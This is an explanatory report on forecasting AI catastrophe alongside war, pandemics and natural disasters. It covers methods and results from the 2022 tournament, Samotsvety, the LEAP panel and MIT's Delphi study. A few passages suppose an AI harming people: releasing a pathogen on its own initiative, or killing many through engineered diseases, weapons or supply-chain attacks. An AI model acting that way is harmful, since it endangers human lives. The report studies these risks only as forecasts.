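# Forecasting AI disruption alongside other large risks, and combining the forecasts

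## What is being forecast, and why are AI and other risks forecast together?

In some forecasting studies, researchers ask the same people how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, how likely it is to cause a disaster, and how likely war, pandemic and other disasters are over the same period. The answers are probabilities or dates, so readers can compare dangers that have little in common, even though advanced AI has no past record from which to estimate its risks.

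Forecasts of AI capability concern what AI systems will be able to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is a survey of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It covered when AI would be able to do particular tasks and when "human-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning roughly that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel whose members answer monthly surveys on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the panel.

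Economic shocks are sudden, large changes in output, jobs or wealth, including upward ones. One definition of "transformative AI", which Hadshar reports in a summary written with the institute, is any scenario in which annual world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Financial crashes and hyperinflation are downward shocks. The remaining forecasts concern geopolitical and other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, pandemics and very large volcanic eruptions, which are usually measured by the number of deaths.

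A planner wants these risks on one scale because the money and staff to address them come out of one budget. If one agency rates a pandemic "high" and another rates an AI accident "severe", the labels don't show which deserves the next million dollars. The United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. According to RAND (2024), a research organisation reporting to the Department of Homeland Security, the act requires the department's secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats that law as a blueprint and says that no government yet has a systematic effort to understand such risks.

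The risks also overlap. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a hypothetical war between great powers in the 2030s, fought with nuclear and biological weapons and made worse by automated weapons systems, that kills at least 600 million people. A government that keeps separate files on war, disease and AI might leave this scenario out or record it in all three.

### Events, thresholds and dates

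Forecasters can give "AI may cause a catastrophe" a probability only after someone defines what counts as the event, how large it must be and by when it must happen. The thresholds in use differ greatly. The lowest one below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on one wave of the LEAP panel. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, set the next lowest for a list of calamities from war to asteroid impact. The two highest come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people spent several months forecasting long-run risks.

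| Event | Threshold | Time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven harm event | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Calamity of a named kind | More than 1 million direct deaths in a single year | Any of the next 10 years | Samotsvety |
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive die within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Hadshar |
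| Extinction | Human population falls below 5,000 | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Hadshar |

A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Ten per cent of humanity is now about 800 million, some sixteen million times as many. The imagined war of the 2030s, with 600 million dead, would kill about 7% of the people alive, so it would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament, though it would be about ten times as deadly as the Second World War. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, give a low probability to the 10% event and a high one to events that any government would regard as a disaster.

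The period in which the deaths must occur matters as well as their number. Samotsvety's forecasters noted that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed about 800,000 people in 100 days, which is just short of their threshold. They also cited an estimate of 3 million excess deaths in Russia over the ten years after the Soviet collapse. Spread evenly, that is 300,000 a year, which would also fall short. Death counts are generally a poor measure of economic shocks, because the deaths are indirect and hard to attribute. One forecaster wondered whether the Great Depression had raised life expectancy in the United States. The institute's "50 deaths or $100 billion" avoids this problem by counting events that meet either threshold, but it therefore puts very different events under one probability.

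Small differences in wording can change whether an event counts as a catastrophe. On Metaculus, a website where the public posts and answers forecasting questions, Tamay (2018) asked whether the human population would "decrease by at least 10%" in any five-year period before 2100. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe is similar, but it is based on the share of people alive at the start of the period who die. Births during the five years don't affect that share, but they do offset a fall in population.

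Sources also set different thresholds for the same word. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage across a civilisation to things such as democratic norms or privacy. The American statute, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), has no numerical threshold. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization". That definition may be adequate for a law, but two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still assign very different probabilities to such events.

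### Two ways to forecast a date

Many of these forecasts are about when an event will happen. Researchers can name a year and ask how likely the event is by then, or name a probability and ask for the year by which the event becomes that likely. When the probability is 50%, the answer is the forecaster's median year, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Answers to fixed-year and median-year questions are points on the same curve, F(t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. A fixed-year question gives F(t) for a chosen t, and a median-year question gives the t at which F(t) = 0.5. To convert one into the other, an analyst needs enough points to draw the curve between them. If a forecaster gives 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, a straight line between those points crosses 50% about two thirds of the way along, so the median falls late in 2046. A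 different shape of curve would give a somewhat different year.

If an event may never happen, its probability curve may never reach 50%, and then there is no median year. Researchers get round this by first asking for the probability that the event occurs, and then for the median year assuming it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the event happens by 2050, and a median year of 2035 if it does happen by 2050. The overall probability that it happens by 2035 is then half of 40%, or 20%. A reader who sees only the year 2035 could easily think the forecaster expects the event by then.

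People answer the two forms differently, even though they are logically equivalent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers some timing questions with fixed years (10, 25 and 50 years ahead) and others with fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The form affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, and it was unclear from the forecasting literature which form is more accurate. To deal with this problem, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* randomly assigned half its respondents to each form. A median year from one survey and a probability by 2050 from another may therefore disagree partly because the questions were phrased differently.

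### Hazard rates and base rates

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A familiar case is the "100-year flood", which the USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains as a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. If the hazard rate h stays the same, the probability of at least one such event in n years is

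1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

because (1 − h)ⁿ is the chance of getting through every one of the n years without it. At 1% a year this gives about 18% over 20 years and 63% over 100. The figure for a century is well short of 100%, since some centuries have two such floods and others have none; *100-year flood* reports that the gaps between them on the Danube at Passau ranged from 37 to 192 years. The same formula links the two forms of a timing forecast: at a steady 1% a year, the probability reaches one half after about 69 years.

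An analyst can also rescale a forecast from one period to another if the hazard rate is steady. A 10% chance over 50 years corresponds to about 0.2% a year, or 2% over ten years. This is reasonable for volcanoes, whose behaviour changes little from one decade to the next, but usually wrong for AI, because the danger depends on what AI systems can do, which changes quickly. A forecaster may put nearly all of a century's AI risk after some future advance and almost none in the next two years. Dividing the total evenly by year would then overstate the risk in the next two years and understate it after the advance.

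Estimates of a hazard rate usually start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. The base rate depends on the threshold, and falls to about 0.2% a year for events that killed at least 10% of the population.

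Samotsvety counted four natural pandemics in the past 100 years that met its threshold (COVID-19, HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968). That gave a hazard rate of 4% a year, or a 33.5% chance over a decade. The 1918 influenza fell just outside the window, and extending the window by a few years to include it would raise the figure to about 38%. The forecasters then listed reasons to go lower, such as better treatments, and reasons to go higher, such as public reluctance to accept restrictions after COVID-19. Forecasters can't calculate a similar base rate for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because there has never been one. They have to argue from looser comparisons or from the details of how one might happen, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

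### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, assuming that another happens. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely may still answer "probably", because the answer is not a forecast of whether the catastrophe will happen.

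Conditional forecasts also let a forecaster build a hard estimate out of easier ones. One member of Samotsvety gave a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within ten years. With superintelligence, the same forecaster put the chance of AI causing a million deaths in a year at 70%; without it, at 20%. The overall estimate weights each conditional forecast by the chance of its condition:

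0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This was the top of the group's range, and a critic would challenge the 40% chance of superintelligence. Cutting that chance to 10% lowers the total to 25%, most of which comes from AI-powered war and misuse without superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute conditions many of its questions on how far AI has come by 2030. In its slow progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The difference between a person's forecasts under the two scenarios is only partly the effect of faster AI, because a world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways too, such as in how hard governments are competing. The institute claims only to identify the added risk "partially".

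### Who answers, and who settles the answer

Elicitation means asking people for probabilities or dates by a set procedure, such as a single questionnaire, a panel that answers repeatedly, a tournament with prizes, or the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback from the others. MIT's researchers used Delphi with 272 experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists question framing, respondent selection and anchoring as standing weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring is the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen, and its effect can be enormous when probabilities are tiny. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about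 a million times lower when given as odds ("1 in so many") than as percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less prone to it.

Domain experts study one of the risks professionally. For a study of AI and biological weapons, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited molecular biologists and biosecurity researchers. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics and mostly no more than two years ahead. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect and update the forecasts of anyone who signs up. Official risk assessors work for governments as employees or contractors, and a statute or ministry often sets their subject and time horizon, such as the 30 years in the American law.

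Resolution is the decision, under rules fixed in advance, about whether the forecast event happened. The Metaculus question on a 10% fall in population opened in October 2018 and is due to resolve on 2 January 2100. Strict rules can exclude events that closely resemble the one being forecast. In mid-2026 the LEAP panel forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released.

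Readers can also misunderstand what forecasters were asked. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that one of the panel's reports presented a figure as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the survey had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer "30%", and may see no chance that most panelists will choose it.

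### Pooling people and combining risks

Writers on the subject use "aggregation" for two operations. Pooling merges several people's probabilities for the same event into one. Combining uses the probabilities of different events to calculate the total risk, which is the probability that at least one of them happens by a given date.

If one forecaster gives nuclear catastrophe a 2% chance and pandemic catastrophe 6%, and another gives them 4% and 2%, a simple average puts nuclear catastrophe at 3% and pandemic catastrophe at 4%. Averaging makes sense across forecasters because they are estimating the same quantity, but it makes no sense across risks. The first forecaster's 2% and 6% average to 4%, yet the chance of at least one of the two catastrophes cannot be lower than the 6% chance of a pandemic catastrophe alone. That chance must be between 6% and 8%, depending on how likely both are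 to happen.

Published tables often mix the two operations. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked for total catastrophic risk in a separate question and pooled the answers by taking the median. Hadshar's table also has a row for biological catastrophe, which nobody forecast directly. That row is the sum of the pooled figures for engineered and natural pathogens. Samotsvety pooled its members' answers separately for each catastrophe and let the categories overlap, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. Each row is usable as a forecast on its own, but adding the rows would count the same event three times.

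## What do forecasters say when asked about AI and other risks together?

People who study global dangers have listed AI beside war and disease for almost two decades. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford, polled participants at a conference there on global catastrophic risks. Respondents gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and, in the figures that Hadshar reproduces, also a 5% chance that AI would make humanity extinct by then. Taken literally, those answers imply that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams's summary of the 2022 tournament, gives the 2008 poll's figure for extinction from biological causes as 2.05%. People who attend a conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, so the poll is weak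 evidence of what scientists in general believed.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. By "existential catastrophe" he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or, for example, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. His other estimates were 3.3% for engineered pathogens, 0.1% for nuclear war, and 0.01% each for natural pathogens and other natural causes. All these figures are one well-informed person's judgement and were not pooled with other people's estimates.

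### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to get forecasts from people who had to defend them against opponents. It had 169 participants, whom Williams counts as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary reverses the two numbers, but it also records 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so Williams' count must be right.

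The organisers recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. They found experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that they had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritise preventing extinction. Few of the experts on any one subject were senior. Of the 14 biorisk experts, for instance, eight were graduate students and one was a professor.

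The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before each submitted new forecasts. The published medians come from the final stage. Each team also wrote up the best arguments for its median and for higher and lower figures.

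Accuracy is hard to reward when the outcome won't be known until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. Participants could also win prizes for good rationales.

The organisers kept biological catastrophe and extinction out of the debates because they feared that a written argument about how a disease could kill a tenth of humanity might help someone bring it about. They put those questions in a separate survey, run before and after the tournament, and did not ask forecasters to explain their answers. The published medians from that survey cover only 2100.

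| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons: superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens: superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
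| Engineered pathogens: biorisk experts | – | – | 3% | – | – | 1% |
| Natural pathogens: superforecasters | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Natural pathogens: biorisk experts | – | – | 0.85% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes: superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause: superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Any cause: experts | – | – | 20% | – | – | 6% |

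The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by every date. Their nuclear estimate was fifty times their AI estimate for 2030, but only two and a half times for 2050 and less than twice for 2100. For extinction, their AI estimate was higher than their nuclear estimate by 2050 and about five times as high by 2100. They evidently expected the danger from AI to grow, and fewer people to survive an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate gives about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, a rough guide to how likely they thought each kind of catastrophe was to cause extinction.

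Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the size of these risks and on some of the ratios between them, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios. They give about the same ratio between nuclear war and natural causes. But in the figures in Hadshar's post, Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is five times theirs. They also disagree about whether engineered pathogens or nuclear war is the larger risk. Ord puts engineered pathogens 33 times above nuclear war, while the superforecasters put nuclear extinction about seven times above extinction from an engineered disease.

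According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the gaps look different as ratios. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For nuclear war, a reader of the institute's announcement cites a nuclear experts' median of 0.55%, which is over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The largest ratio, a hundred to one, is for extinction from engineered pathogens, but only seven biorisk experts answered the survey after the tournament, so one or two people could have moved their median a long way.

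Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller epidemics, which the organisers did allow them to debate. The superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the biorisk experts gave 8.14%. For engineered pathogens, the figures were 4% and 10.25%. Williams reports that the experts expected fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, even though they gave higher odds of an engineered catastrophe. She suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or that the experts may have had in mind routes that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

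### What the participants argued about

One of the two main disputes in the teams' written rationales on AI was whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time. Sceptics pointed to the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI, and doubted that making systems larger would keep improving them without new breakthroughs. Others answered that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

The participants also disagreed about how an AI could kill so many people. Those who gave high figures named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has invented yet, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. Their opponents thought the logistics would be very difficult. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find them. That is a good argument against extinction,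 which here means a population below 5,000, but it barely applies to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people live in or near cities. It may explain part of the gap between the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe and their 0.38% for extinction.

In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because they are for the people who answered this later survey. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Disagreement about whether such AI will arrive by 2070 therefore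 accounts for some of the gap, but most of it concerns what happens afterwards.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had strong incentives to persuade one another. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The first pattern need not reflect confirmation bias, since someone who expects the danger to begin only after some future advance would also forecast little risk in the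 short run and much more later.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane reasons. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited over a week for feedback, by then having forgotten the details. This participant had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that anyone changes their mind about such complex questions in a written comment thread. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

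Between the first survey and the second, both groups' median forecasts of extinction from natural pathogens fell about tenfold, as did the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens. The number of biorisk experts who answered fell from 14 to seven, so the change in their median may partly reflect which experts remained.

People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war. Two participants' AI forecasts could therefore differ because one was more pessimistic in general, rather than because they disagreed about AI. Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts by this score put catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters had better reciprocal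 scores than the experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-run questions whose answers are now known.

The two groups disagreed about the size of the risk from AI but largely agreed that it should get the largest share of extra resources. The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophe. AI received the largest share in every case except that, after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less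 money than nuclear risk in total but was more neglected at the time.

### Asking about nuclear war separately

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, participants in the tournament forecast not only nuclear catastrophe and extinction but also whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030. They also forecast signs that more countries were acquiring nuclear weapons. Participants had to guess what governments would do in the meantime. Williams considers this a limitation of the tournament, because a low forecast may mean that the danger is small or that the forecaster expects governments to deal with it.

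In a 2024 study, the institute tried to separate the two for nuclear war. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* describes interviews and surveys in which 110 domain experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and how particular policies would change it. They thought Russia and NATO were the most likely adversaries, but spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including those between China and the United States and between India and Pakistan. They believed that six measures together, including a crisis communications network and reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch, would halve the risk.

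### Ten years and a million deaths

Samotsvety's forecasters considered a much nearer date and a much lower death threshold. In October 2024, seven of them estimated the chance that each of several calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year within the following decade. Not all of them answered every question, and only three gave a figure for accidental releases of dangerous biological or chemical material. For some physical hazards, such as volcanoes and asteroids, the group used a calculation instead of pooling its members' opinions.

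| Calamity | Probability within ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% |
| The unexpected | 21% | 15–30% |
| A third world war | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8–10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05–3% |
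| Financial crisis | 0.59% | 0.2–2% |

These are the figures in Samotsvety's summary table, but the text below it gives 25% for war and 15% for a world war. The text probably omits a forecaster whom the table includes. The table's ranges start at 18% and 5%, but the lowest individual forecasts in the text are 20% and 10%. Adding a forecaster at 18% for war and 5% for a world war, and pooling by the group's stated method, brings the results to 23% and 12%.

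The forecasters agreed much more closely on war than on AI. Their war forecasts given in the text range from 20% to 40%, and several people reached them by similar reasoning. One started from the two world wars of the past hundred years, then put the chance of a conflict over Taiwan at 15% and the chance that it kills a million people in a year at about 40%, which gives 6% from Taiwan alone. Another used data on war deaths from 1400 to 2000 and arrived at 21.5%. The six individual forecasts on AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and one member reported going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%. The pooled AI forecast of 10% lies between two camps, and only one of the six forecasts matched it.

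The 21% for "the unexpected" covers events that are not on the list. One forecaster found it funny that this was among the most likely categories after the group had tried to list everything that could go wrong. Another was worried by it, because probabilities are only as good as the list of possibilities people assign them to. There is little evidence for the figure, since it comes from four people and nobody calculated a base rate, but leaving the row out would amount to a forecast of zero.

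Economic disaster ranks near the bottom because the group was counting deaths. One member gave a 15% chance to a financial crisis of the relevant kind, but only 2% to one with enough excess deaths to count. Another argued that hyperinflation could cause hardship but would not itself kill a million people, while a US government default might.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

In the ninth wave of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to the tournament's definition of catastrophe, with one important change. It asked for separate forecasts on the assumption of slow and of rapid AI progress by 2030. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave the following chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

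| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the rapid scenario as raising the risk about fivefold. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. This would make sense if the panel thinks slow progress mostly postpones the danger, because the two scenarios would then differ most in the early years. In their written reasons, even the optimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The forecasters disagreed about whether the death toll would reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity, with some expecting smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting long before then.

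The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The institute calculated AI's share of this risk for each respondent and took the median, which was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. By that reasoning, a nuclear war started with the help of AI counts as an AI catastrophe, so the high share partly reflects how catastrophes are classified. Other experts thought the main dangers apart from AI were substantial in their own right.

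Most of the panel expected AI to cause a far smaller disaster, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about AI catastrophe in 2022, but they thought this smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did. The panel thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

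Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives the experts overall probabilities of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These products are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Other questions in this wave covered cybercrime and democracy, and the institute planned to ask next about the benefits of AI.

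### Twenty-four ways for AI to go wrong

MIT's Delphi study concerns AI alone, but other studies list many of its 24 risks under different names, such as weapons, unemployment and environmental damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which organisations and governments take pragmatic precautions.

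The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 under business as usual. The highest estimate in the published top five was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", which means AI systems that are good at tasks such as deception, weapons design or cyberattack. Reckless competition between developers or states was at 16.6%. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

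These numbers are less alarming than they would be under the tournament's definition of "catastrophic", because the threshold here is lower. Losses of $100 billion are enough, which is about a tenth of one per cent of the world's annual output. A bad year for AI-related fraud or the failure of one cloud provider might come close. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at the top level may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also warn against treating 10% as an objective line, since a small change in the wording of the scale could push a risk across it. Their categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

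### Why the figures cannot go into one table

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.73% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. Samotsvety gave it 10% within ten years. These forecasts are hard to compare because Samotsvety's threshold was a million deaths, about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's. Samotsvety's members could also count wars in which AI played a large part, whereas the LEAP question was about catastrophes that AI causes directly.

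Forecasts that share a definition can still come from different kinds of experts. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, using the same threshold and date, the LEAP experts put it at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A person's overall forecast should lie between their answers for the slowest and fastest progress, so the LEAP experts were probably less worried than the tournament's, even though AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. The most likely explanation is that the tournament's organisers had sought out people who already worked on existential risk, and an expert panel assembled in another way will contain fewer of them.

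The date of the forecasts also matters, because the tournament's participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Their figures remain the most detailed available for AI and other risks side by side, and writers still cite them. Saeri and colleagues, for example, say that the tournament's forecasters gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. That was the median for the 29 AI experts, but the 88 superforecasters gave a figure about an eighth as large.

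The studies also summarise their answers differently. The tournament and LEAP figures are medians. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and Samotsvety used a kind of average that gives more weight to very low answers. The choice of method can change the result as much as a real disagreement between forecasters. For example, Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI have a mean of about 17% and a median of 13%, but the group's own method gives a pooled value of 9.7%.

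Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems, because the same people answer under the same definitions. AI's share of the total risk may also be easier to compare between studies than the level of risk, since a generally pessimistic forecaster gives higher estimates for both AI risk and total risk. Based on the superforecasters' medians in 2022, AI made up roughly a quarter of all catastrophic risk by 2100. The LEAP experts' median share was about 30% if AI progress was slow. These figures agree only roughly, because the first is a ratio of two medians and the second is a median of ratios. The LEAP experts' share also more than doubled when they assumed rapid progress.

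## How is one risk given a single probability?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of how likely 13 kinds of hazard are to cause human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or some other global catastrophe. Some researchers had counted how often similar events had happened, some had modelled the steps that could lead to a disaster, and some had extrapolated from small disasters to large ones. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument.

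### Counting, extrapolating and modelling

Natural pandemics are frequent enough to count, but the resulting probability depends on what counts as one event. Samotsvety found 12 years in the past century in which pandemic deaths exceeded a threshold share of the world's population, but only four in which they rose above that threshold from below. Its base rate of four in 100 years gives about 34% over a decade. Treating all 12 years as separate events would count a pandemic that lasted several years more than once, which would triple the base rate and give 72% over a decade.

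The record of volcanic eruptions is longer but harder to interpret. Samotsvety's forecasters made three estimates of the chance per decade that an eruption kills a million people. They first guessed that three to ten eruptions in the past 2,000 years would each kill that many if they happened today, which gives 1.5% to 5%. They then started from the 1815 eruption of Tambora, the latest that might have been large enough, and allowed a 10% to 50% chance that a similar one would kill a million people now, which gives about 0.5% to 2.4%. Lastly, they multiplied the frequency of very large eruptions by the chance that one hits a big city without enough warning or disrupts a whole region, and got 0.09% to 0.48%. The highest of these figures is more than 50 times the lowest. The group settled on 0.2% to 2%, partly by judgement.

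Researchers who have data on many small disasters but no large ones can fit a curve to the death tolls and extend it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries this with over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The death tolls in the data span a factor of a thousand, and the curve is extended by a further factor of ten million. If the curve bent down only slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

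An analyst can also model an unprecedented disaster as a chain of events that have each happened before. For instance, a laboratory-made pandemic could start if a worker caught the pathogen and containment then failed, so its probability is the chance of the infection multiplied by the chance that containment then fails. In a fault tree, the analyst works back from the disaster through all the combinations of failures that could produce it. A Bayesian network also represents how one failure changes the chance of another. These methods make the reasoning easy to check, but the inputs can still be subjective. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of researchers used the same simple model of a laboratory-made influenza pandemic and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

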